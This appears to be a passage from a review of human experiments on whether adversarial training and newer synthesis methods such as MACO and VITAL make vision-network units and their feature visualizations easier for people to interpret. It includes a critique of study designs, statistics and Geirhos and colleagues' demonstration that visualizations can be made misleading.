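$$\frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}})-a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)}$$

This ratio varied widely between trials, and accuracy tended to rise with it. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole frame, any square will hide about the same amount of it, so the participant has almost nothing to predict. Some of the errors probably come from trials like this rather than from a poor understanding of the unit.

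For this reason, the 67% in the covering task and the 82% in the forced-choice task can't be compared directly. The forced-choice queries come from opposite ends of the ranking, while the covering queries are two copies of one strongly activating photograph that differ only in the position of a square. In both tasks, participants first find what the reference images have in common, but in the covering task they then have to predict the effect of an intervention. Still, the advantage of photographs depends on the task, since online participants did 19 points better with photographs in one task and no better in the other.

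### A baseline from a standard network

Both studies used only GoogLeNet with standard training, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training helps. Their visualizations came from a method that Olah and colleagues had refined on this same network. A ResNet-50, standard or robust, may need different settings, and poorly chosen settings could make its units look harder to understand than they are.

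The accuracy figures are also a poor baseline for judging a robust network tested in a different experiment. Accuracy with visualizations ranged from 64% to 82% on GoogLeNet alone, depending on the units, the participants, the number of reference images and whether the experiment took place in a lab or online. If a robust network scored 75% in a new experiment, nobody could tell from these studies whether that was an improvement. Researchers would have to test a standard network too, with the same procedure and similar participants.

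High scores in the natural condition also make improvements hard to detect. If people already get 92% right with photographs for a standard network's units, a robust network can add at most eight points, even if its units are much easier to understand. Scores with feature visualizations have more room to rise, so a forced-choice test with extreme queries is more likely to detect an improvement in the visualizations than an improvement in the units.

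## Does adversarial training help people predict activations?

Adversarial training helps when people learn about a unit from feature visualizations. In the one large experiment comparing robust and standard networks, people predicted activations significantly better after seeing visualizations of a robust ResNet-50's units than after seeing those of a standard ResNet-50's units. But photographs were still far more useful than visualizations, and the researchers reported no similar gain when people learned from photographs.

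The experiment, by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), compared nine networks. They mainly wanted to know whether larger networks, or networks trained on more data, have units that are easier to understand. They added a robust ResNet-50 because earlier work, including a paper by Engstrom and colleagues, had found that robustness improves feature visualizations.

### Units, images and participants

The researchers chose 84 units from each network, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit within that layer. Picking from all units at once would have drawn mostly from later layers, which usually have more channels. They skipped the very first convolutional layers because people can look at those filters directly. The robust and standard ResNet-50 have the same layers, so their units were sampled in the same way. The comparison with GoogLeNet is less controlled because its units came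 only from the last layers of its building blocks, as in earlier studies.

The researchers used Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images and two query photographs. They took the photographs from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images. For each unit, they set aside the 180 most strongly activating photographs as references and used the next 20 as queries, then did the same at the bottom of the ranking. The strongly activating queries were among the top 0.02% of images, an even more extreme selection than in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

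This gave 20 sets of images per unit, and the researchers used ten of them. Three people answered each set, so every unit received 30 responses. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct responses, and random guessing gives an average score of 0.5.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each saw one network in one condition. After at least five practice trials, they completed 40 real trials on 40 different units, mixed with five easy catch trials. The researchers kept recruiting until 63 people per network and condition had passed the checks, giving $63\times 40=84\times 30=2{,}520$ responses for each network and condition. The comparison of the robust and the standard ResNet-50 therefore uses about 10,000 responses across the two conditions.

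Zimmermann and colleagues rejected people who missed more than one catch trial, needed too many attempts at the practice trials, or spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions. They also rejected anyone who took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds overall, or who chose the same position on screen in over 90% of trials. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every check. Another 10,570 failed only because the same person had taken part more than once.

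The exclusion rules removed a large share of the data, 43%. They were the same for every network and didn't depend on how well someone did in the real trials, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between the robust and the standard network. Because of the rules, though, the scores come from fairly careful workers.

The researchers published the responses, with confidence ratings and reaction times, as a dataset called *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It also contains the query and reference images for 767 units. Version 1.0 is slightly smaller than the dataset in the paper. It has just over 120,000 responses, of which more than 69,000 passed the checks.

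### Tuning the visualizations for each unit

A fair test in the synthetic condition needs visualizations that are about equally well made for every network. Researchers had mostly tuned the standard method on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that its settings did not transfer to other networks. The best values depended on the network and the unit's position in it, and sometimes differed even between units in the same layer. Any single set of values would have favoured some networks over others.

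The researchers chose two settings separately for each unit. The first was the number of gradient ascent steps. The program took at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient's average size over a sliding window was larger than in the window before.

The second was the weight of the diversity term. A larger weight makes a unit's images more varied but makes high activations harder to reach. The researchers used the largest weight they could find at which the visualizations still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

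Suppose a unit's strongest photograph gives an activation of 12. The search starts with a weight of 1 and multiplies it by 10 until the visualizations fall below 12. If they reach 15 with a weight of 10 but only 9 with a weight of 100, the right weight is between 10 and 100. The search then halves that range six times, which narrows it from 90 to about 1.4, and keeps the largest weight it tried that still gave at least 12.

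Tuning the diversity weight removes the most obvious advantage for GoogLeNet, but it equalizes only how strongly the images activate a unit, not how readable they are. The tuning could even put standard networks at a disadvantage. Gradient ascent can raise a standard unit's activation a long way with faint patterns, so the generated images might still activate the unit more than its strongest photograph does, even with a very large diversity weight. Large weights can add irrelevant details to the images, as Olah and colleagues had warned. If the search gave standard units larger weights relative to their activations, some of the robust network's advantage could come from the tuning. The paper does not test this, and the researchers say that they could not revisit every choice in the recipe.

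However, the standard network's visualizations were regularized with random shifts and rotations, which Engstrom and colleagues did not use when they compared their two ResNet-50s. A gain for the robust network in this experiment is therefore more informative, because it is a gain over regularized visualizations.

### How large a difference could the experiment detect?

Suppose 24 of the 30 responses for a unit are correct. Its interpretability score is 0.80, with a standard error of

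$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}}\approx 0.07$$

The unit's true score could easily be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.94. Even this range is a little too narrow, because the formula assumes 30 independent responses, but three people answered each set of images. If a set is easy, all three will probably get it right. The scores are too imprecise to rank individual units closely, but averages over 84 units are much more precise.

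Zimmermann and colleagues chose these numbers after a pilot study in which they and other members of their lab judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The same people judged both networks, so differences between participants could not affect the comparison. The average scores differed by 0.1, and scores within a network had a standard deviation of 0.15. The paper doesn't say which network did better. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size:

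$$d=\frac{0.10}{0.15}\approx 0.67$$

They decided that a difference of less than 10 percentage points between two networks would not matter in practice, even if it was statistically significant. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at a significance level of 0.01, they needed 86 units per network. With 30 responses per unit and 40 trials per participant, this would have required 64.5 participants, so they settled for 84 units and 63 participants.

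The 10-point threshold is a judgement, and quite a demanding one. If participants either know the answer or guess, a gain of 10 points means that they know the answer in 20 more trials out of every 100. A gain of five points would mean 10 more, which some people would consider useful.

The experiment can miss a gain of that size. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the pilot, the difference between two network averages has a standard error of about

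$$0.15\sqrt{\frac{1}{84}+\frac{1}{84}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. The researchers compared every pair of networks, which makes 36 pairs in the natural condition, and used a Holm correction to limit false alarms. The correction compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/36\approx 0.0014$, and relaxes the limit step by step as long as the tests succeed. Under the strictest limit, a difference has to be about 7 points to count as significant. Under the most relaxed one, about 4.5 points are enough. These are only rough figures, because the researchers used a test based on ranks (the Conover test) rather than on averages.

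A significant result in this experiment probably reflects a difference of several points, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest difference. The same research group later called the 2023 results a "noisy average over a few units" in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

### Better scores with visualizations

In the synthetic condition, the robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the standard one, an increase Zimmermann and colleagues call substantial. The robust network also scored significantly higher than every other network they tested in this condition except GoogLeNet.

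| Network | Role in the comparison | Significantly below the robust ResNet-50 with visualizations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Standard counterpart of the robust network | Yes |
| WideResNet-50 | Wider version of ResNet-50 | Yes |
| DenseNet-201 | Deeper network with a different layout | Yes |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Similar design, trained on 400 million images with captions | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional network, 89 million weights | Yes |
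| GoogLeNet | Oldest and smallest network, 6.8 million weights | No |
| ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | Vision transformers, which do not rely on convolutional filters | Not tested |

The paper shows average scores as bars in a chart and significance as shaded cells, but doesn't give the numerical scores or exact p-values for the robust and standard networks. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, although the calculation above suggests at least four or five points. The paper also doesn't report whether the gain reached the 10-point threshold. Readers could calculate the exact gain from the released responses.

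In the natural condition, all nine networks scored about 80%, and most differences between them were not significant. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 83% for the standard ResNet-50 and 80% for one vision transformer. The standard ResNet-50's score left room for an improvement of up to 17 points, whereas the 92% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment would have left only 8. High scores could still hide a small gain, but they are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a large one.

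Photographs also remained much more useful than visualizations for predicting how units in the robust network respond. Robustness narrowed the gap by improving the visualizations, but photographs are still the better place to start.

Units that were easy to predict in one condition were often not easy in the other. The rank correlation between a unit's natural and synthetic scores was 0.27 for the robust network and 0.11 for the standard network. A correlation of 1 would mean that the units ranked in the same order in both conditions, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. With 84 units per network, the difference between 0.27 and 0.11 could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that robust visualizations show more of what people learn from photographs. Noise in the scores lowers both correlations, but probably not by enough to explain why they are so far below 1.

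Participants were also less confident with visualizations than with photographs for all the networks. Their confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for only two of the seven when they saw visualizations. The researchers weren't sure of those two, so for most networks, participants' confidence didn't show whether they had understood a visualization.

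The researchers used the scores from photographs to look for properties that might explain why some units were easier to predict than others. A unit's depth in the network correlated only weakly with its score in both ResNet-50s (0.09 for the robust one and 0.16 for the standard one). They also expected units to be easier when the activation has a clear peak in one part of the image, since people would then know where to look, but found no reliable relationship.

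A third idea was that units that respond to few images would be easier to predict, because they might respond to something very specific. In the robust network, units that stayed inactive on more images had somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation was much weaker in the standard network (0.07). Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong pattern across the networks. They tested many combinations of networks and properties, so a few correlations of this size are not very surprising.

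### Robustness or lower accuracy?

Besides being more resistant to attack, a robust network is usually much less accurate on clean images than a standard one. In the synthetic condition, networks with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher interpretability scores. The least accurate network in the study, which classified about 60% of images correctly, was probably the robust ResNet-50, given how much adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy. GoogLeNet, the other network that did well with visualizations, is also less accurate than newer designs.

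Less accurate networks may simply have units that are easier to visualize. The two explanations may overlap, since the robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' model is less accurate because it ignores faint patterns. Testing a standard ResNet-50 stopped early in training, at around 60% accuracy, could help separate them. If its visualizations helped people as little as those of the fully trained network, low accuracy alone would be a poor explanation.

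The trend is weak evidence because it comes from only seven networks. GoogLeNet had a further advantage because researchers had developed the visualization method on it, and the tuning may not have fully removed that advantage. Without GoogLeNet and the robust network, only five networks remain, too few to say much about accuracy.

### Does the gain contradict the paper's conclusion?

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither size, data, architecture, nor training scheme improves interpretability. They write in the introduction that there are "no practically relevant differences" between any of the networks, and their project page makes the stronger claim that none of these design choices had a significant effect. Taken literally, that claim contradicts the significant gain the paper reports for the robust network.

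The paper's weaker claim could still be true if the gain was significant but smaller than 10 points. But it is odd to call a gain substantial if it doesn't matter in practice. Without the exact scores, readers can't check whether the researchers meant this.

We can better reconcile the two by asking how well people predict a unit's activations with the best explanation available. For every network in the study, photographs were at least as helpful as visualizations, and people got about 80% right with them. Better visualizations don't raise this figure unless they outperform photographs. By this measure, the study found no training method that clearly made units easier to understand, even though adversarial training made visualizations more useful.

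This fits the claim that robustness improves the visualizations without making the units easier to understand. However, the experiment can't rule out an improvement of a few points with photographs, so the evidence that the visualizations improved is stronger than the evidence that the units stayed equally hard to understand.

The gain still matters even though photographs work better than visualizations. Researchers who are going to use visualizations anyway have some reason to expect more useful ones from a robust network.

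### Less extreme photographs

So far, all the queries came from the far ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, using less extreme queries and the same reference images. The table shows where the strongly activating queries came from. The weakly activating ones came from the matching positions at the other end of the range.

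| Difficulty | Position of the strongly activating query | Approximate rank among 1.28 million images | Gap between the two queries, if activations followed a normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Just below the reference images | 181–200 | 7.2 standard deviations |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 standard deviations |
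| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 standard deviations |

The last column is only an illustration, because real activations may not follow a normal distribution. But it shows why the first step can make a large difference. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do, but the gap between the two queries has already shrunk by about a third.

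With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling as the task became harder. With visualizations, which the researchers tried only for the standard ResNet-50, it fell almost to chance. The paper is inconsistent about which queries it used with the visualizations. The text describes them as the first step, which would be the 99th percentile, but the chart labels them "hard", which elsewhere means the 95th. Either way, the query photographs were still in the top 5% for the unit, and the visualizations gave people almost no help in recognizing them.

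The harder task would be unfair if units responded to different things at different strengths. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, found a unit that responds very strongly to dog faces and less strongly to flowers. Someone who had seen only dog faces could not be expected to pick out a flower. The researchers checked whether activations formed separate groups and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they considered the task fair.

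This check is not very convincing. It covers the distributions for 15 units from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder tasks. Also, if a unit's responses to dogs and to flowers each vary a lot, the two groups can overlap and form a single smooth peak. If units do respond to different things at different strengths, the reference images are also a problem, because they show only part of what a person would need to know.

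Scores in the easy task were a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall. Some units that almost everyone got right with extreme photographs became difficult with less extreme ones, while accuracy fell less for others. By mistake, the researchers tested only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study at every difficulty level, but they found the same sharp decline when they analyzed those 63 alone.

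Nobody ran the harder tasks with the robust ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether its visualizations would have kept some of their advantage or accuracy would have fallen almost to chance, as it did for the standard network. The measured gain applies only to telling apart photographs from the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range.

### Choosing by elimination

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study answered by elimination, and a later control experiment showed that this makes scores harder to compare across networks.

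Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination helps. They repeated the natural condition for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry little or no information about what activates the unit. If people had relied only on the strongly activating images, accuracy would have fallen to 50%. Instead, it was 60.0% for the standard ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

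The baseline therefore differs between networks. The ResNet-50 scored three points higher than the transformer in the original experiment, but Colin and colleagues calculate that it was 23 points above its own baseline, while the transformer was 27 points above its own. They conclude that raw scores from different architectures are not comparable.

Subtracting the baseline is a crude correction. Someone who recognizes the right query might also have been able to rule out the wrong one, in which case the subtraction removes credit for real understanding. But the experiment shows that a difference of a few points between two networks may come from how easily people can eliminate the wrong answer.

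No one has measured this baseline for the robust ResNet-50. It has the same architecture as the standard ResNet-50, but adversarial training changes its units, so its baseline could be higher or lower. This makes the similar scores in the natural condition harder to interpret. For example, if elimination worked less well for the robust network, equal scores would mean people had learned more from its strongly activating photographs.

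The same problem affects the synthetic condition, where participants saw nine visualizations that raise the unit's activation and nine that lower it. Robustness should make both kinds clearer, so some of the gain could come from better pictures of what suppresses a unit. Those are useful, but they aren't what people usually mean by understanding what a unit responds to. Repeating the experiment with only the strongly activating visualizations would show how much of the gain remains.

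### One robust network

The most serious limitation is that the experiment includes only one robust network. The significance test treats the 84 units as a sample from that network, so it shows that this robust ResNet-50 differs from this standard one, but it doesn't measure how much two robust networks trained the same way from different random starting weights would differ.

The five networks that scored below the robust ResNet-50 vary widely in design, size and training data, and most differences between networks in the synthetic condition were not significant. It therefore seems unlikely that the only adversarially trained network stood out from all five for reasons unrelated to its training. However, GoogLeNet scored about as well without adversarial training, though with a visualization method that researchers developed for it.

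The experiment also covers only one perturbation budget, and the paper does not state its size. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* found that gradients matched the data best at intermediate levels of robustness, so visualizations might follow a similar pattern. Training with a small budget might improve visualizations while preserving most of the network's accuracy, and a very large budget might make them worse.

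The result may not extend to vision transformers either. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two with photographs but not with synthetic images, because the usual method did not produce coherent images for them. Another method seemed to produce readable images, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise, which makes it partly a random search. When the researchers removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. None of the transformers was adversarially trained, so it is unknown whether robustness would have made the usual method work.

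No one seems to have published a replication with other robust networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes a similar test of feature visualizations with 191 online participants, but it compares visualization methods on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, not robust and standard versions of the same network. Colin and colleagues collected more than 15,000 responses on six vision transformers, using new tasks in which people point to or describe what activates a feature. They do not describe any of the six as adversarially trained, and they list robustness as a factor that may affect interpretability but that they did not study. Other researchers have used the 2023 responses to check automated scores, as in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which adds no new human data on robust networks.

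Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 per participant, including those they later rejected, and spent about $12,000 in total. At the same pay and rejection rate, testing five ResNet-50s with different perturbation budgets in the synthetic condition would take roughly 550 participants and cost about $1,500 before fees. Salman and colleagues have already trained networks at a range of perturbation budgets, so researchers would not need to train new ones.

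## Why do natural images help more than visualizations, even for a robust network?

Adversarial training improved feature visualizations, but they were still less useful than photographs, so noise-like patterns can't be the only problem. The test may favour photographs because the queries are photographs too. Networks may also process synthetic images differently from real ones, or the usual method of making visualizations may be poor. More than one of these explanations could be true, and some have better evidence than others.

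### Matching photographs with photographs

In the forced-choice task, the natural exemplars and the queries come from the same dataset, and both are drawn from the images that activate the unit most and least, so they share much more than the feature that activates the unit. If the top photographs for a feather unit mostly show birds outdoors, the strongly activating query probably shows a bird outdoors too, with similar light and background. A participant can choose correctly by matching any of these. A visualization of the same unit may show only feathers, which the participant then has to find in a photograph that otherwise looks nothing like it.

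An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose participants recognize what causes the activation in half of the trials, whichever references they see. In the other half, people with photographs can match something incidental, such as the background, 60% of the time. Otherwise everyone guesses. The expected accuracies are

$$p_{\text{photo}}=0.5+0.5\,(0.6+0.4\times 0.5)=0.90,\qquad p_{\text{vis}}=0.5+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$$

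Photographs win by 15 points, although both groups know exactly as much about the cause.

Whether this is unfair to visualizations depends on what the explanation is for. If the background is a reliable sign, it makes sense to use it to predict activations for ordinary photographs, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how the unit would respond to a feather boa on a desk.

None of the human experiments described so far measured how much participants relied on resemblance, so this argument has not been tested directly. The best indirect evidence comes from the covering task, where both queries are copies of one photograph and so resemble the references about equally. As the argument predicts, online participants did no better with photographs than with visualizations. However, people without any references did only seven points worse, which left little room for a difference to show.

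The argument applies equally to robust and standard networks, so it could explain why the gap remained. It could also explain the robust ResNet-50's gain with visualizations. Robust visualizations look more like real objects, so people may find them easier to match with photographs even if they isolate the cause no better.

### Do visualizations activate the same units as photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead. They reasoned that if a visualization of a "cat" unit explains how the network handles photographs of cats, the visualization should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

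They tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one class, so the right answer is known in advance. They picked 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations of each with Olah and colleagues' method, and recorded the activations in every layer. Then they calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations for pairs of images, and rescaled it within each layer:

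$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares a photograph with a visualization of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a different class does.

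The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where cat photographs were about as similar to cat visualizations as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. It rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Differences only in the earliest layers wouldn't matter much, since a visualization can have odd colours and still show the right object. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the differences continue into layers that supposedly respond to object parts and complex concepts. They conclude that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

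I think that conclusion is too strong. The correlation covers every position in the activation maps (802,816 values in the largest layer), and photographs of any two classes tend to share some layout, such as a subject in the middle and sky at the top. Visualizations often lack this layout, which could cancel the benefit of containing the right parts and leave their scores near 0. Averaging each channel's map first, as the human experiments do, would show whether layout affects the result.

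An anonymous reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, a set whose classes don't appear in ImageNet. Two same-class photographs from these sets still had far more in common than a photograph and a visualization, except in the last few layers. So unfamiliar images don't necessarily get low scores. But each of these pairs comes from a single unfamiliar set, whereas the original comparison pairs a familiar kind of image with an unfamiliar one. Pairing ImageNet photographs with paintings of the same class would be a stricter control.

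The researchers suggest that this difference in processing may explain why people do better with photographs. This is plausible, but they did not test whether units are easier for people to predict when their visualizations activate the network more like photographs do. Their comparison also covers only class units, while the human experiments used channels from throughout the network. They ran the comparison only on the standard GoogLeNet, so it is unknown whether a robust network processes its visualizations more like photographs.

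### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. One construction starts with an existing feather unit, with activation $F$, and an existing donut unit, with activation $D$. A small added network detects whether the input is a photograph ($z=1$) or a visualization in progress ($z=0$). A new unit then combines all three, using a large constant $k$:

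$$A=\max(0,\;D-kz)+\max(0,\;F+kz-k)$$

Suppose $D=3$, $F=8$ and $k=100$. For a photograph, the first term is $\max(0,-97)=0$ and the second is 8, so the new unit copies the feather unit. During gradient ascent, the first term is 3 and the second is $\max(0,-92)=0$, so the new unit copies the donut unit. Its visualization shows a donut, although the only photographs it responds to are of feathers.

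The detector's task is easy because gradient ascent starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. The researchers used this method to swap the visualizations of all the units in GoogLeNet's last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another construction, which needs no detector, gives each unit an added component that stays at zero for photographs and switches on only at the much higher activations that gradient ascent reaches. In a standard ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

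Both tricks also worked on a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel value. The detector, a small network trained on GoogLeNet's visualizations, still distinguished the robust network's visualizations from photographs with 99.19% accuracy, however natural they may look to people.

The second trick needed an adjustment because visualizations and photographs produced more similar activations in the robust network, and some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to the visualization. The researchers had to let the added component switch on earlier, which lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%. This is some evidence that a robust network processes the two kinds of image more similarly, but it concerns only how strongly a unit responds, not which earlier units cause the response.

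These demonstrations show that a readable visualization can be completely wrong, but they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading ones. They also give no reason to prefer photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note that someone who can modify a network can also manipulate its top photographs, and cite work that did so.

### What a unit's extremes leave open

The paper's theoretical result is about what anyone could learn from visualizations, however good they are. Suppose a person knows the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They could always guess the midpoint $m$ for a new image $x$, and would never be wrong by more than half the range:

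$$m=\tfrac12\,(f_{\min}+f_{\max}),\qquad |f(x)-m|\le\tfrac12\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

This guess doesn't use the images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that if a person knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, no way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error. They also prove that no method is guaranteed to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

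Two hypothetical units that respond to single-pixel images show why. Both are least active when the pixel's brightness is 0.2 and most active when it is 0.8. As brightness increases from 0.2, the first unit stays close to its minimum until 0.5 and then climbs, while the second climbs immediately and is close to its maximum by 0.5. The units have the same visualizations but respond very differently to a pixel of medium brightness.

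The proof assumes that the visualizations are the true extremes, which gradient ascent may not find, and it covers only the worst case. For any unit that a person reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualizations that they would misread. How often training produces such misleading units is an open question. Knowing that the activation only rises as the pixels get brighter would not help, but knowing a tight limit on how steeply it can change would. In the example, each unit's activation has to rise at about twice the average rate between 0.2 and 0.8, so a low enough limit would rule out both units.

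This gives a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to produce more reliable visualizations, since their outputs tend to change less steeply. It fits the gain that Zimmermann and colleagues measured. But the guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the outputs can change across all possible images, and adversarial training only discourages steep changes near the training images.

People score well above chance with visualizations, which Geirhos and colleagues argue is compatible with reliable prediction being impossible. The forced-choice queries come from opposite extremes, so they are easier to judge than arbitrary images. More importantly, an observer's way of reading visualizations can happen to suit a particular unit. The same observer would do badly on some other unit with the same visualizations, and has no known way to tell in advance which unit they are looking at.

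The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theorem less relevant to real networks. People scored above chance on average across randomly chosen units, so trained networks seem to contain more units that people read correctly than units that mislead them. The researchers ask whether the training data or procedure might make the first kind more common.

The theorem also can't explain why photographs work better, because the same reasoning applies to them. Two units can have the same top photographs and respond differently to every other image. Only the comparison of activations inside GoogLeNet could explain the difference.

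The theory led to one prediction that the researchers could check against human data: simpler units should be easier to understand from visualizations. They started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, those with smaller angles in the first steps tended to have higher interpretability scores (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

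### Better images from the same network

If poor synthesis is the problem, a better method should help people without any change to the network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested one that they call MACO. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Olah and colleagues' method adjusts both. In deep networks this lets through too much fine, high-frequency detail, which makes the images hard to read. MACO fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

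$$x^{*}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi^{*}}\right),\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Their magnitudes $r$ are fixed, and $\varphi^{*}$ contains the phases that activate the unit most. An optional mask then fades out regions that hardly mattered during the optimization.

The researchers recruited 191 people online for a version of the covering task. Participants saw visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no references. Each person completed 57 trials, judging units for 19 classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. This appears to be the same experiment that *Sparks of Explainability* describes, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

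One of the two squares covered the region that mattered most to the unit. In a pilot, the other square often landed on the background, and people without references were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues therefore placed the second square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

The study excluded 17 participants who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. That is about 9% of the sample, more than the 5% expected even if everyone had guessed, so something may have led these people consistently to the wrong answer. The paper doesn't report which experimental conditions they were in. If misleading visualizations were responsible, the exclusions removed relevant evidence.

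MACO images helped significantly more than standard visualizations. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high without the mask and 1.5 times as high with it. For example, if people got 60% right with standard visualizations, they would get about 74% and 70% right with MACO images. Standard visualizations did not help significantly compared with no references, but a small benefit is still possible, since the reported differences imply that the odds were about 1.3 times as high with them.

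The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks. The researchers chose a statistical model in which MACO's advantage is the same for every network, but a model that let the advantage vary by network fitted almost equally well (scores of 11,481 and 11,482, where lower is better). The study is therefore weak evidence on whether MACO helps more with some networks than others.

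*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) departs further from the standard method because it doesn't maximize the unit's activation. It collects 50 photographs or photograph patches related to the unit, and adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to theirs. Suppose a channel's values at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 for the synthetic image, and 2, 0 and 4 for the photographs. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets become 4, 0 and 2, and it changes the image to bring its values closer to them. This discourages the repeated patterns that are common in other visualizations, because photographs rarely produce so many high values at once.

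In the main human study, 58 volunteers rated how well visualizations matched a class name and how well visualizations of hidden units matched photograph patches that strongly activate those units. They also described visualizations in their own words. About ten times as many VITAL images as competing images got the two highest ratings. People's descriptions of VITAL images were also closer to the correct class, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher on an automated text measure.

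These results are weak evidence about whether people can predict activations. For hidden units, participants rated how closely the images matched the kind of patches VITAL had used to make its images, which favours VITAL. The free descriptions are better evidence, but they covered only class units. For those units, VITAL chooses its photographs by class label rather than by the unit's responses, so a recognizable dog may come as much from the 50 dog photographs as from the network.

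A smaller study with 42 people was closer to the earlier experiments. It used a forced-choice procedure based on the covering task, with four class units and nine hidden units from ResNet-50.

| Reference images | Class units | Hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion (classes only) | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah and colleagues' approach | 90.5% | 87.3% |

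The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for hidden units. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers for class units and eight for hidden units. The second difference is about 1.9 standard errors if the answers were independent, which is suggestive at best. Görgün and colleagues don't report a group without references either. Since people without references reached 83% in the MACO pilot, the visualizations may have contributed little to some of these high scores.

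MACO's study is therefore the stronger evidence that visualizations can become more useful without adversarial training. Neither paper included natural exemplars in its human prediction test, so it is unknown whether the improved visualizations help as much as natural exemplars do. Both methods also use properties of real photographs, which makes their images more like the queries. This resemblance could explain part of VITAL's ratings, but it explains MACO's gain less convincingly because the two queries in each MACO trial came from the same photograph.

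### Telling the explanations apart

One experiment could test both networks with several kinds of reference image, such as standard visualizations, MACO images and photographs. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in robust networks, so MACO and adversarial training may partly fix the same problem. In that case, MACO should help people more with the standard network than with the robust one. If it helped equally with both, adversarial training would probably have a benefit that a better visualization method can't provide. If MACO images worked as well as photographs, poor synthesis would be enough to explain why natural images originally helped more than visualizations.

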